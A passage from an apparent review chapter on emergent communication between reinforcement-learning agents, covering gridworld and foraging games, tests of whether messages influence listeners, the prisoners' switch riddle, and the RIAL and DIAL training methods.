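The speaker can also guide the listener step by step. In *Learning to cooperate*, Kajić, Aygün and Precup (2020) trained agents to navigate gridworlds this way and found that their symbols came to stand for directions and places, such as the upper left room. Kalinowska and colleagues built on this work. In their main maze, the listener starts at the bottom centre and the target is in one of the four corners, nine steps away. At each junction the listener has to turn left or right. Both agents earn a reward of 1 if the listener reaches the target within 100 steps. The agents learn by Q-learning and share neither network weights nor gradients.

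With free messages at every step, the agents learned to reach the target reliably. In *Towards Situated Communication in Multi-Step Interactions*, Kalinowska, Davoodi and colleagues (2022) compared them with agents whose channel was switched off. Without messages, a listener that could see nothing always failed, and one that saw three squares ahead but had no memory succeeded about a quarter of the time. Adding memory let the listener search the maze and usually find the target, but its efficiency was only about 0.45, where 1 means always taking the shortest route. This controlled comparison shows that communication helped in episodes of up to 100 steps, with nothing shared between the agents.

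The agents learned to communicate much more easily here than in Treasure Hunt, partly because the speaker sees everything and only has to speak. A listener that sees nothing has no other source of information, so it loses little by following a weakly informative message. The speaker's map also rotates with the listener, so a left turn always looks the same. Most importantly, a symbol sent at a junction can affect the listener's next move.

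A further experiment in *Over-communicate no more* tested that last point. The speaker sent its whole message at the start, using one, two or three symbols, and the listener saw it at every step. Even one symbol allowed five possible messages, enough to distinguish the four corners. When the listener could see none of its surroundings, these pairs failed, while pairs that communicated throughout succeeded. When it could see three squares ahead, both kinds of pairs succeeded, but those with a single early message learned more slowly and usually took longer routes.

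The maze, agents and targets were the same in both conditions, so the experiment is a controlled comparison of early and timely messages. It does not compare one-turn with multi-step games, because the listener had to walk in both conditions. Forgetting the message cannot explain the result either, since the message stayed in view. However, a blind listener with only an early message has to keep track of how far it has walked, which probably explains the outright failures.

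With one early symbol, the best pairs averaged 12 steps. They had learned only one bit of a two-bit code, signalling left or right but not top or bottom. A wrong guess at the second junction adds three steps out and three back, so half the trips take 9 steps and half take 15, which gives the average of 12. Learners in larger one-turn games fall short in a similar way when they use one signal for several states. Both arrangements had long episodes, so the difficulty came from the distance between a message and the decision it was meant to inform.

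### Paying for messages

Kalinowska and colleagues also penalised communication. When the speaker received a fixed penalty of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1 for every symbol except a null symbol, few pairs learned to solve the task reliably, and speakers went nearly quiet early in training. This is unsurprising because a speaker that picks among the five symbols at random sends a penalised one four times in five. At 0.05 per symbol, it loses about 2.5 in discounted reward over a failed episode of 100 steps, while success is worth at most 1. Starting with no penalty and raising it later restored success, but by then the agents had formed habits and sent only slightly fewer messages.

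A different penalty, making the listener stand still for a step to request a symbol, worked much better. Each request delays the reward by one step, which reduces it by 1%, and has no effect if the listener never reaches the goal. Agents learned about as well as when messages carried no penalty. Listeners without memory made about 2.06 requests per episode when they could see ahead and 9.76 when they couldn't, close to the ideal 2 and 9. Listeners with memory could have asked once at the start, but still asked at the junctions, where they could use the answer immediately. In some of the other mazes, asking led to slightly longer routes.

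### Foraging in pairs

In these experiments, the agents had fixed roles, with one sending information to another that listened and moved. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues dropped these fixed roles. In their score game, two items lie on the grid and each agent can learn the score of only one. Both agents must pick up the higher-scoring item at the same moment. They receive +1 if they succeed, plus a bonus of up to 1 for speed, and −1 otherwise. The agents can't see each other, so they can't take hints from each other's movements.

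The order game also requires memory. For the first six steps the agents stand still on opposite sides of the grid while two items appear at different times. They must then collect the items together in the order in which they appeared. A message gets through only if the agents are on neighbouring squares, so they have to remember what they saw, meet, and talk before they can choose.

Each agent has its own network, with separate parts that process the view, the position and the incoming symbol. The agent looks up the symbol in a private table of learned vectors. A recurrent layer combines the outputs of these parts and produces a move, a symbol and an estimate of future reward. Each agent learns by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far one update can change the policy. The agents share the reward but no parameters, gradients or value estimate.

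In the score game, pairs trained together succeeded 98.7% of the time. Groups of three agents, paired at random during training, reached 97.7% in the score game and 97.5% in the order game. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues tested the value of messages only in the score game. They used only cases with two high-scoring items, because an agent that sees a very high or very low score can guess the answer alone. On these hard cases, agents with messages succeeded 85% of the time, while agents trained without them succeeded 40% of the time, or 60% if they could see each other. This comparison is well controlled, but it doesn't show how often agents without messages would succeed across all cases, where agents with messages reached about 98%.

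A short calculation can supply one. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the agents get one attempt. A higher score only strengthens the case for an agent's own item, so the best silent rule is to go there if its score exceeds some threshold. With thresholds $a$ and $b$ for the two agents, the chance that both choose the better item is

$$(a+b)-\frac{(a+b)^2}{2},$$

which is never more than one half. Agents that succeed 98% of the time must therefore be using the messages, unless they can exploit repeated attempts.

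### What the foragers' messages meant

A simple classifier did better than chance at recovering facts about an item from the sequence of symbols. In the score game these were the item's position and score, and in the order game they were its position and time of appearance. This is positive signalling about things that are out of sight or in the past, but it doesn't by itself show that the listener uses each of these facts.

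Agents that had trained with only one partner succeeded just 6.5% of the time when paired with a copy of themselves. Each had learned to speak one code and understand another, which works when two agents communicate only with each other. Training in groups of three raised the success rate to 94.4%, and letting pairs also practise with their own copies raised it to 96.8%. In a ring of 15 agents that practised with copies and with their immediate neighbours, success and similarity of language declined gradually as the distance between agents increased.

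The size of the channel had little effect. Success between different agents stayed between 97% and 98% with 4, 8, 16 or 32 symbols. A measure of whether similar situations produce similar messages stayed between 0.31 and 0.35 with up to 16 symbols, then fell to 0.25 with 32.

The skills transferred poorly to new layouts. In the score game, success fell from 96% on the training grid to 33% on a 9-by-9 grid, and to 53% with a single obstacle in the middle. In the order game, one obstacle reduced success from 97% to 28%. These tests change both navigation and communication, so they can't show which one failed.

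Several design choices in the foraging games offset some of the difficulty of training agents independently. Successful score games last about five steps, so discounting has little effect. The agents know their exact positions, and the reward depends directly on choosing the right item, with little unrelated reward to obscure the connection. The entropy bonus on messages is also a fifth of the bonus on moves, so it should do less to make the speaker's messages random. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues did not vary these choices one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. They expect that harder tasks may require agents to share gradients or parameters.

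Even with this help, learning was slow. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* notes that learned protocols often need a great many samples. In the order game, for example, agents began to converge after about a billion steps, or at least 50 million episodes of up to 20 steps each. The picture-guessing networks of Lazaridou and colleagues were almost perfect after 50,000 games. The tasks, networks and algorithms all differ, so the thousandfold gap is only a rough indication of how much more training is needed when agents must also move and remember.

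## Matrix games in which agents only seem to communicate

The foragers' symbols carried information, but that did not prove that their partners used it. Lowe and colleagues built simple games that make it easy to test whether agents use the messages they receive. In these games, an agent's messages predicted its own next action but had almost no effect on the agent that received them.

### The games

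In each round, two agents see two payoff tables, which give each agent's reward for every combination of actions. The tables differ, so the agents' interests overlap only partly. One agent, chosen at random, sends a symbol. The other sees it and sends one back, and then both act at the same time. The games range from two actions and four symbols per agent to eight actions and ten symbols. Each agent learns from its own reward using REINFORCE.

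When the tables stayed the same in every round, the agents did not learn to communicate. Each settled on one action, or they cycled between actions if their interests were opposed. To make the other agent harder to predict, Lowe and colleagues then drew new table entries each round from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 3. After this change, the messages began to look meaningful.

The main evidence was speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message $m$ and its own next action $a$:

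$$SC=\sum_{a}\sum_{m}p(a,m)\ln\frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}.$$

The probabilities are frequencies counted over many games. The logarithm is natural, so one bit corresponds to 0.693. Suppose an agent goes left and right equally often and has two symbols, A and B. If it always sends A before going left and B before going right, its speaker consistency is 0.693. If it keeps to this code only 80% of the time, the score is

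$$0.8\ln\frac{0.4}{0.25}+0.2\ln\frac{0.1}{0.25}\approx0.193.$$

In the 2-by-2 games, the agents scored 0.202, about the same as this 80% code, while random messages scored 0.001. The agents' messages also had lower entropy than random ones, and a plot of one agent's behaviour showed it clearly signalling its next action.

### Scrambling the messages

Lowe and colleagues then trained new agents whose messages never arrived. Each agent still sent a symbol, but the other received one drawn at random. Nothing an agent sent could affect its partner, so no code could be useful. Speaker consistency hardly changed:

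| Training condition | 2-by-2 games | 4-by-4 games | 8-by-8 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Scrambled messages | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for actions and messages | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

Rewards hardly changed either. In the 2-by-2 games the agents averaged 1.43 with real messages and 1.42 with scrambled ones.

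A second test looked at the listener directly. The causal influence of communication measures how much the listener's action depends on the message when everything else stays fixed. The tester takes one game, feeds the listener each possible message in turn, and records its action probabilities $\pi(a\mid o,m)$, where $o$ is the rest of what the listener sees. If the speaker would send $m$ with probability $p(m)$, the influence in that game is

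$$\sum_m p(m)\sum_a \pi(a\mid o,m)\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid o,m)}{\bar\pi(a\mid o)},\qquad \bar\pi(a\mid o)=\sum_m p(m)\,\pi(a\mid o,m).$$

The final score is the average over many games. If the speaker is equally likely to send A or B, a listener that goes left 90% of the time after A and 10% of the time after B has an influence score of 0.368. A listener that goes left 70% of the time after either symbol has a score of zero.

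Calculating the score within each game matters because pooling games can hide the effect of messages. For example, a listener might copy the symbol in half of the games and do the opposite in the other half because the payoffs differ. Counts pooled over all games would show no relation between message and action, even though the message determines every action. An older measure, instantaneous coordination, pools the games and so misses this kind of listening.

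The agents in Lowe and colleagues' matrix games were signalling, but their messages rarely had much effect on the agents that received them. The reported influence scores for the 2-by-2 games have a minimum of 1.386, the logarithm of the number of symbols, although the procedure as printed would give zero for a message with no effect. Only the excess over this minimum indicates influence, and it averaged 0.022. The score was within 2% of the minimum in 89.3% of the 2-by-2 games and 99.9% of the 8-by-8 games.

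### Why useless messages predicted actions

The cause was the network's design. Each agent had one set of hidden layers, with one output for actions and another for messages. For the agent to choose good actions, these layers had to form different representations of games that called for different actions. The message output used the same representations, so the agent tended to send different symbols in those games too.

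To show this, suppose the agent has only one hidden number, which is $+1$ when it is about to go left and $-1$ when it is about to go right. The message output gives symbol A a score of $0.7$ times this number and symbol B a score of $-0.7$ times it, where 0.7 is a random starting weight. After a softmax turns these scores into probabilities, the agent sends A before 80% of its left moves and B before 80% of its right moves. This is the same code as in the earlier example, with a speaker consistency of about 0.19, although the message output has not been trained.

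The last two rows of the table support this explanation. Leaving the message output untrained kept most of the effect, while giving messages their own network removed most of it. Lowe and colleagues say the effect disappeared completely, which fits the 2-by-2 and 8-by-8 games better than the 4-by-4 games, where 0.124 remained.

The listeners also had little reason to use the messages. Lowe and colleagues trained a separate network to predict an agent's action from the payoff tables, and adding that agent's message to the input barely improved the prediction. In Treasure Hunt, by contrast, the finder knows something the collector cannot see. The matrix games are therefore good evidence that a measure of communication can mislead, but they do little to explain why agents fail to communicate when they need to.

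The same false signal appeared when Lowe and colleagues gave the agents a memory of the previous five rounds and trained them with an actor-critic method that also counted later rewards. In 2-by-2 games, speaker consistency was 0.169 with real messages, 0.195 with scrambled ones and 0.016 with separate networks. However, the payoffs were still new in each round, so an early message could not help with a much later decision, whereas in a gridworld it can.

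### Correlations in longer tasks

Measuring the listener instead of the speaker does not show that agents communicate if the measure is only a correlation. In *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2021) trained four predators to catch prey in episodes of 50 steps. They measured listening by how well a classifier could predict an agent's action from the messages it had received. But if two predators are near the same prey and one sends a message describing it, that message may predict the other's move towards the prey even if the other ignores it. In a better test, they replaced one agent's messages with random ones. The team did worse than with the agent's own messages or with messages chosen by a person.

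A similar problem affects *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*, in which two agents must occupy two different goals on a 6-by-6 grid. A single network chooses each agent's moves and its one-bit messages. One agent moved up 13.5% of the time after receiving 0 and 4.5% after receiving 1, but both agents could see the whole grid, so its layout could have shaped both the message and the move. Setting every message to 0 lowered success only from 89.4% to 88.6%, and from 31.9% to 30.3% when the agents could see only part of the grid.

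In a larger 10-by-10 grid, agents with the channel succeeded 30.8% of the time and agents trained without it 0.0%. Part of this gap may come from poor training of the baseline rather than from communication. Even agents that moved at random would sometimes land on both goals within 200 steps, so the agents without the channel had probably failed to learn the task at all.

### A procedure for long tasks

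The recommendations of Lowe and colleagues, together with later work, suggest four steps for testing communication in a long task:

1. Train some agents with the channel and others without it, from scratch and with equal care, and compare their rewards.
2. Train a third set with scrambled messages. Any signalling score that they also reach is no evidence of useful communication.
3. Take the agents trained with the channel and replace their messages with real messages from other episodes, leaving everything else unchanged.
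4. Follow the effects of a replaced message for long enough to include the decision it could inform.

The first comparison, which Eccles and colleagues made in Treasure Hunt, shows whether the channel increases the agents' reward. An increase is good evidence of communication, but agents can communicate without earning more reward if a fixed convention would have let them coordinate equally well.

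The third step cannot replace the first, because a false message can be worse than none. A collector that relies on its partner's messages will go down the wrong shaft after a swapped message, whereas a collector trained without messages would have learned to search. The drop in reward therefore measures how much the listener relies on messages, and it may be larger than the reward that communication adds.

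### Why setting messages to zero can mislead

Many researchers simply set the messages of trained agents to zero and see whether performance falls. Lowe and colleagues warn that neural networks can fail on unfamiliar inputs even if the missing messages contained no useful information. Suppose a listener turns left when this score is positive:

$$e+5\,[\text{A received}]+5\,[\text{B received}]-5,$$

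where $e$ is its own evidence for going left and each bracket is 1 if that symbol arrived and 0 otherwise. In training one symbol always arrives, so the score is always $e$ and the listener ignores which symbol it was. Set both inputs to zero and the score becomes $e-5$. The listener now turns right almost every time and its performance collapses, although it never used the content of a message.

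Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, separated the effect of receiving any message from the effect of its content in language models. One model passed its internal numerical representations to another, which then answered a question. On 60 competition mathematics problems, the smaller of the two models they tested gained 15.00 percentage points from receiving a message. A message written for a different problem still gave it 8.33 points, so only 6.67 came from the content. On easier problems, the two effects nearly cancelled. Receiving any message lowered accuracy by 6.17 points and the right content raised it by 5.17, for an overall effect of −1.00 point. Each test involved a single handover rather than a long sequence of actions, but the same comparison works in a gridworld.

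A randomly chosen replacement message can be correct by chance. In Treasure Hunt, a quarter of random swaps would name the right shaft, so the test would understate the listener's reliance on messages by about a quarter. To prevent such matches, *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026), which swaps messages between test questions, requires the new message for one set of questions to come from a question with a different answer.

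In *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, Cope and Schoots (2021) define listening more strictly, in a way that also does not rely on silence alone. A listener has sensitivity $s$ if its response to the message it received differs from its response to at least $s$ other messages. An agent that notices only whether a message arrived has a sensitivity of 1, because only silence changes its behaviour. A collector that responds differently to each of four shaft names has a sensitivity of at least 3.

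### Effects that arrive later

The causal influence score above measures only a message's effect on the listener's next action. Suppose the collector is at the left end of the top corridor and the finder signals the third shaft. The collector moves right next, as it would if the finder had signaled the fourth shaft, so the two messages have the same immediate effect. The collector's actions differ only once it reaches the third shaft, and the reward is affected about a dozen steps after that.

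A longer measure replays the episode from step $t$ with the real message $m$ and with a replacement $m'$, and compares the reward over the next $k$ steps:

$$\Delta_k=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{k}r_{t+j}\,\middle|\,m\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{k}r_{t+j}\,\middle|\,m'\right].$$

Here $k$ has to cover the whole trip to the treasure. Testing all four alternatives to every symbol one agent sends in a 500-step episode would take 2,000 replays. Lowe and colleagues suggest sampling a few messages from the speaker's policy instead, though they left the multi-step version to future work. Testing two alternatives at each of ten steps would take 20 replays. If the speaker repeats a symbol, the tester also has to replace the repeats, or the next one will undo the change.

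In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, Wu and Xiao (2026) ran a test of this kind with two independently trained agents in a ten-step task. Each agent sees its own private state, one of three values, only at the first step, and both agents must keep acting on both states. With messages, they acted correctly on the partner's state 91% of the time, against 33% without. The no-message condition used a silence symbol that the agents knew from training, which is a safer comparison than an unfamiliar zero.

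In one version, each sender also received an echo of its last message, which was sometimes wrong. Wu and Xiao forced an error and let the sender respond. They then delivered the response unchanged or replaced it with either silence or the same sender's symbol from the same step of another episode. They scored the listener from the next step to the end of the episode, and subtracted the effect of the same replacement when there had been no error. The real response raised the listener's accuracy by 7.5 percentage points compared with silence and by 7.9 compared with the symbol from another episode. The effect was positive in all ten pairs, so the content of a single message affected what the listener did over several later steps.

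A message can also have a large immediate influence on a listener without helping it. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning via Communicative World Models* (Martinez, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes gridworld experiments in which one agent observes and sends vectors of numbers to another that acts. The researchers measured how far each message shifted the listener's next action from what it would do after a vector of zeros. Random messages had the most influence, because they distracted the listener, but they did not help it learn. The influence of real messages rose while the listener was learning and fell once it had mastered the task.

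This is a particular risk in methods that use influence to reward speakers or train listeners. Martinez and colleagues multiply influence by an estimate of how much the message helped, so the speaker gets no credit for merely disrupting the listener.

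## Passing gradients between agents in the prisoners' switch riddle

In 2016, Foerster and colleagues trained speakers on the same tasks in two ways, from reward alone and by passing the listener's error back through the message. Research on learned communication is still divided between these two approaches.

### The riddle

A warden keeps prisoners in separate cells. Each day the warden picks one at random, possibly someone who has been picked before, and takes that prisoner to a room with a light bulb and a switch. The prisoner sees whether the bulb is on and may flip the switch. The prisoner may also announce that everyone has visited the room. They all go free if the announcement is true and die if it is false. The prisoners can agree on a plan beforehand, but after that they can communicate only through the bulb.

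The original riddle has a hundred prisoners and no deadline. Foerster and colleagues used three or four prisoners and treated the switch as a one-bit message that only the agent in the room can see. A correct announcement earns a reward of 1, a false one −1, and no announcement 0. To keep the computation manageable, they ended each episode after $4n-6$ days for $n$ prisoners, or 6 days for three prisoners and 10 for four.

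This deadline limits what communication can add. Three prisoners have a 74% chance of all visiting within six days, so even agents that always knew who had visited would average a reward of only 0.74. If the prisoners never communicated and whoever was in the room on the last day always announced that everyone had visited, they would be right 74% of the time and average 0.48, or 65% of the maximum. With four prisoners, the same rule achieves 72% of the maximum.

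One bit is enough for three prisoners to do as well as possible. In the code that the trained agents found, from the second day onwards, "off" means that one prisoner has visited and "on" means that two have. A prisoner visiting for the first time turns the bulb on if it is off. If it is already on, he must be the third, so he announces that everyone has visited. Returning prisoners leave the bulb as it is.

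With four prisoners, the bulb would have to show whether one, two or three prisoners had visited, which a single bit cannot do. In a well-known plan for the riddle without a deadline, one prisoner is the counter. Each of the others turns the bulb on once, only the counter turns it off, and the counter makes the announcement after turning it off $n-1$ times. This plan never fails, but with four prisoners it takes about 19 days on average, nearly twice the limit.

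Foerster and colleagues also counted the possible policies. On any day a prisoner observes one of three things: being outside the room, being inside with the bulb off, or being inside with it on. By day $t$ there are $3^t$ possible histories, and for each the formula allows four combinations of action and message. Over $T$ days, this gives

$$4^{3+3^2+\dots+3^T}=4^{(3^{T+1}-3)/2}.$$

For ten days the result is $4^{88572}$, a number with more than 53,000 digits. The paper gives this as the size of the problem with four prisoners, but by its own formula it is the count for one prisoner, and the count for all four is $4^{354288}$. The formula also includes choices that the prisoners don't have, since a prisoner outside the room can't make the announcement or touch the switch. Without those choices, the exponent for one prisoner falls to 59,048, which still leaves far too many policies for the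 agents to find a good one by trying them all.

### Learning from reward alone

Reinforced Inter-Agent Learning (RIAL) treats a message as one more action to choose by Q-learning. On each step:

1. The agent's recurrent network receives its observation, the incoming message, its own last action and message, and a number that identifies the agent. It then updates its hidden state.
2. The network estimates a value for each action and, separately, for each message. With ten actions and 16 messages it needs 26 outputs instead of one for each of the 160 combinations.
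3. The agent picks an action and a message separately, and Q-learning updates the value of each.

The value of a message therefore depends only on what the speaker earns and observes afterwards.

RIAL agents can each train their own network independently, or they can all use copies of a single network. Sharing a network is a mild form of centralised training in which everything one agent learns is immediately available to the others. The copies can still behave differently because they receive different observations and identifying numbers.

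### Passing the listener's error back

Differentiable Inter-Agent Learning (DIAL) chooses actions in the same way but produces messages differently. Instead of estimating values for "on" and "off", the speaker's network outputs a real number $m$. During training, the algorithm adds random noise $\varepsilon$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ and squashes the result with a logistic function, so that the listener receives a number between 0 and 1:

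$$\hat m=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(m+\varepsilon)}}.$$

After training, a threshold replaces this formula. The listener receives 1 if $m$ is positive and 0 otherwise, so the deployed agents use only the discrete channel.

The noise prepares the speaker for the threshold. With $\sigma=2$, the setting for the riddle, noise within one standard deviation turns $m=0$ into anything from 0.12 to 0.88, which tells the listener very little. If $m=6$, the same noise produces values between 0.98 and 1. To be understood, the speaker has to output large positive or negative numbers, which the threshold later turns into 1 and 0 with little loss.

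The listener uses $\hat m$ to estimate the values of its actions. Q-learning already adjusts the listener's weights to reduce its squared error, the squared difference between its estimate and the target. DIAL also works out how that error would have changed if the message had been slightly different, and passes the answer back to the speaker. With two agents, if $\delta'$ is the listener's error and $\hat m'$ is the listener's own next message, the signal for a message sent at step $t$ is

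$$\mu_t=\frac{\partial(\delta'_{t+1})^2}{\partial\hat m_t}+\mu'_{t+1}\,\frac{\partial\hat m'_{t+1}}{\partial\hat m_t}.$$

The first term is the message's effect on the listener's error at the next step. The second is its effect on the listener's next message, multiplied by that message's effect on later errors. Training works backwards from the end of the episode, so the gradient from an error on day 4 can reach the prisoner who set the switch on day 2 through the prisoner who set it on day 3. The change to each of the speaker's weights is $\mu_t$ multiplied by the slope of the logistic function and by that weight's effect on $m$.

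A message can also change the listener's memory and so affect an estimate several steps later. The printed formula omits this delayed effect, but backpropagation through a recurrent network includes it.

The speaker's gradient comes from the error in the listener's value estimates, not from the reward itself. The speaker therefore learns to send whatever makes those estimates more accurate, which is generally information the listener lacks. In a long task, this training signal is only as good as the estimates. If a message changes where the listener walks, and this leads to a reward 200 steps later, the speaker can learn from that reward only once the listener's network has learned to predict it.

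### A reward that cancels out

To explain why DIAL learned where RIAL failed, Foerster and colleagues give a small game with the reward

$$r=(-1)^{s_1+s_2+a_2}.$$

The speaker sees a random bit $s_1$, and the listener sees another, $s_2$. The speaker sends one bit, and the listener then chooses an action $a_2$, which is 1 or 2. The rewards for $s_1=0$ are as follows, and their signs flip when $s_1=1$.

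| | $a_2=1$ | $a_2=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $s_2=0$ | −1 | +1 |
| $s_2=1$ | +1 | −1 |

If the listener chooses at random, the reward averages zero whatever the speaker sees or sends. The speaker's estimates settle at zero and their average error is also zero, so RIAL's training favors neither message.

The gradient in DIAL need not cancel. Write $v=(-1)^{s_1}$ for the sign that only the speaker knows, and $u=(-1)^{s_2+a_2}$ for the sign that the listener sets by its choice. The reward is then $uv$, so this is the one-bit guessing game again, with the listener trying to match $v$. Suppose the listener values a choice at $u(b+w\bar m)$, where $\bar m$ is the message rescaled to run from −1 to 1, $b$ is a bias towards one choice, and $w$ is the weight on the message. Its squared error is

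$$\left[u(b+w\bar m)-uv\right]^2=(b+w\bar m-v)^2,$$

because $u^2=1$. The listener's choice has dropped out, and the derivative with respect to the message is $2w(b+w\bar m-v)$.

With $b=0.2$, $w=0.1$ and $\bar m=0$, the derivative is −0.16 when $v=1$ and +0.24 when $v=-1$. Training moves the message against the derivative, so the message rises when $v=1$ and falls when $v=-1$, and the speaker begins to distinguish the two cases. The listener still picks $u=1$ whatever the message, because $0.2+0.1\bar m$ is always positive, so a RIAL speaker would earn the same reward with either symbol. A DIAL speaker can start learning as soon as messages affect the listener's estimates, even if they don't yet affect its choices.

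But the derivative is still multiplied by $w$. If the listener's network ignores the message, then $w=0$ and the speaker receives no gradient. The listener cannot learn to read a message that doesn't depend on $v$. DIAL therefore keeps the product structure of the one-bit game, in which each agent's gradient depends on what the other is already doing. DIAL still helps because random starting weights rarely make $w$ exactly zero, and because the random variation in $u$ no longer hides the signal. If a listener has already learned to disregard the channel, passing gradients may not undo that. This could have happened in the gridworld of Hazra and colleagues, where some listeners ignored the speaker even though training passed gradients through the messages.

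### Prisoners and digits

Foerster and colleagues tested both methods with and without a shared network. They also tested the methods on a five-step game in which each of two agents sees an image of a handwritten digit and has to name the other's digit. On every step, each agent sends one bit and makes a guess, but only the guess on the fifth step counts, earning a reward of 0.5 if it is right. The last message arrives too late to use, so each agent can send only four useful bits, enough to distinguish 16 possibilities.

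| Method | Three prisoners | Four prisoners | Five-step digit game |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAL, shared network | Optimal, and fastest | Best of the four | Optimal |
| DIAL, separate networks | Optimal | Similar to RIAL with a shared network | Short of optimal |
| RIAL, shared network | Optimal | Below DIAL with a shared network | Failed to learn |
| RIAL, separate networks | Optimal | No better than agents without a channel | Failed to learn |

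With three prisoners, all four methods found an optimal policy within 5,000 episodes, so independent training can succeed when episodes last six steps. The methods differ only in the harder tasks. With four prisoners, separate DIAL networks did about as well as a shared RIAL network. Passing gradients therefore helped about as much as sharing parameters in this task, and the best result needed both.

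In an earlier paper, *Learning to Communicate to Solve Riddles with Deep Distributed Recurrent Q-Networks* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016), the same researchers trained agents that shared a network but did not pass gradients to each other. With three prisoners, the agents reached the optimum. After about 3,500 episodes they began to use the bulb and to outperform agents with a disabled switch. Agents without a shared network could barely learn even the three-prisoner version, yet separate RIAL networks solved it in the later paper. The two papers used different network designs and training settings, so whether independent training succeeds here seems to depend on such details.

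In most runs with four prisoners, the earlier agents came close to 90% of the maximum, well above the 72% they could get by announcing on the last day. They typically used the bulb to show whether two or three prisoners had visited. The fourth visitor always made the announcement, but about 5% of the time someone made it too early. In some runs the agents did little better than the silent rule.

In the digit game, the DIAL agents learned a binary code and sent one bit per step. The listener had to remember the first bit for several steps before it led to any reward, so DIAL can handle some delay. The RIAL agents had to find the same code by trial and error while their partners were also guessing.

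These tasks leave out much of what makes longer ones hard. The warden decides who enters the room, and the early guesses in the digit game have no effect, so the agents never have to learn to move. The agents also get little unrelated reward that could obscure the value of a message, and episodes last at most ten steps.

### From real numbers to bits

DIAL agents send real numbers during training but bits afterwards, so they can learn a code that stops working once training ends. Without noise, a prisoner could learn to send 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 for one, two or three visitors, but a threshold that turns each message into a single bit can't keep all three distinct. Foerster and colleagues found noise essential in the riddle. The speaker's outputs stayed near the middle unless noise was added, which separated them into two clusters, one for each position of the switch.

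How much noise the agents need depends on how much they gain by sending extra information. In a two-step version of the digit game, each agent could send only one bit to describe one of ten digits. At $\sigma=0.5$, the agents learned to pack more than one bit into the real-valued messages used in training, and their performance fell to about 70% of its training level once a threshold cut each message to one bit. With five steps, the agents could send four bits, which is enough to identify the digit, and the same noise caused no loss.

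*An In-Depth Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning using Backpropagation* (Vanneste, Vanneste et al., 2023) compared DIAL's method with several alternatives. One, the straight-through estimator, sends the listener a 0 or 1 from the start but calculates the gradient as if there were no threshold. In a game where five agents had to work out whether they all held the same number out of 256, this noiseless method came close to the maximum score after about 5,000 training iterations. The noisy methods began to improve only after 15,000, because the speakers first had to produce numbers large enough to stand out from the noise. However, in a similar game with ten agents, where a random bit of the message flipped half the time, the noiseless method scored 5.1 out of 10 and DIAL's scored 9.9. Vanneste and colleagues suggest that noise helps speakers explore possible codes.

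Other tests used tasks with movement, in which a speaker knows which of three landmarks is the target and a listener has to go there. The score depends on the listener's distance from the target, so values closer to zero are better. DIAL with Q-learning averaged −22.3. The average improved to −13.1 when an actor-critic method with a centralised value estimate trained the movements instead, with gradients still passed through messages in the same way. Much of the remaining difficulty therefore lay in learning to act.

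With several listeners, DIAL's original noise unit averaged −29.3, hardly better than the −30 or so that agents can reach without communicating. Some runs came much closer to the goal, while others failed completely. A hybrid that sends discrete bits but keeps the noise and the logistic function's slope for the gradient averaged −19.5. It was the only method that worked in every task tested.

### One network or several agents?

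Agents that pass gradients to each other may not be separate while they learn. Lazaridou and Baroni see such agents as one large network, and argue that the discrete bottleneck is what makes a simulation truly multi-agent. Eccles and colleagues accept that the method improves performance but object that it "effectively models multiple agents as a single entity". *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) calls centralised training less realistic than training each agent independently.

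Foerster and colleagues reply that many real problems allow centralised training, such as preparing a group of robots in a simulator. They also compare the gradient to the quick nonverbal cues a human listener gives to show understanding. This comparison is weaker because a nod shows only that a message worked, while the gradient shows how each number in the message should change, given the listener's exact weights.

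For engineering, the reply holds as long as the agents will work only with each other. *Generalizing Emergent Communication* (2020) points out that the method cannot train an agent to communicate with humans or hard-coded programs, whose internal states are inaccessible. DIAL also offers little evidence about how separate learners could arrive at a shared code, because its agents pass gradients to each other while the code forms.

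Cutting the gradient connection between agents can leave the speaker with no training signal. *Fully Independent Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that if a separate network produces an agent's messages, and each agent learns only from its own observations and incoming messages, that network never updates. Its remedy blocks gradients through incoming messages but changes the learning scheme so that every agent's message network still updates. Agents trained this way learned to communicate.

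### Differentiable communication in 2025 and 2026

DIAL is still in use. *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2025) applies it to simulated computer networks, where each agent guards one part and sends one-bit warnings. In larger networks, DIAL outperformed QMix, a centralised training method without messages. *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses DIAL in a maze where agents must first find the channel. *Interpretable Emergent Language Using Inter-Agent Transformers* (2025) combines DIAL's approach with transformers to make the messages easier for people to understand.

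Newer methods can pass exact gradients through a discrete channel, which removes the mismatch between training and deployment. *Learning what to say and how precisely* (Kapoor, Bhisikar et al., 2025) extends one such method, in which the speaker and listener share a random number. Suppose the speaker wants to send 0.37, the channel divides the range into steps of 0.25, and the shared random number is 0.05. The speaker adds 0.05 to 0.37 to get 0.42, which falls in the step from 0.25 to 0.5, and sends that step's label. The listener takes the step's midpoint, 0.375, and subtracts 0.05 to get 0.325. Over many random numbers, the listener receives the original value plus evenly spread noise that does not depend on that value. A small increase in the speaker's number therefore raises the received number by the same amount on average, so the gradient passes through unchanged.

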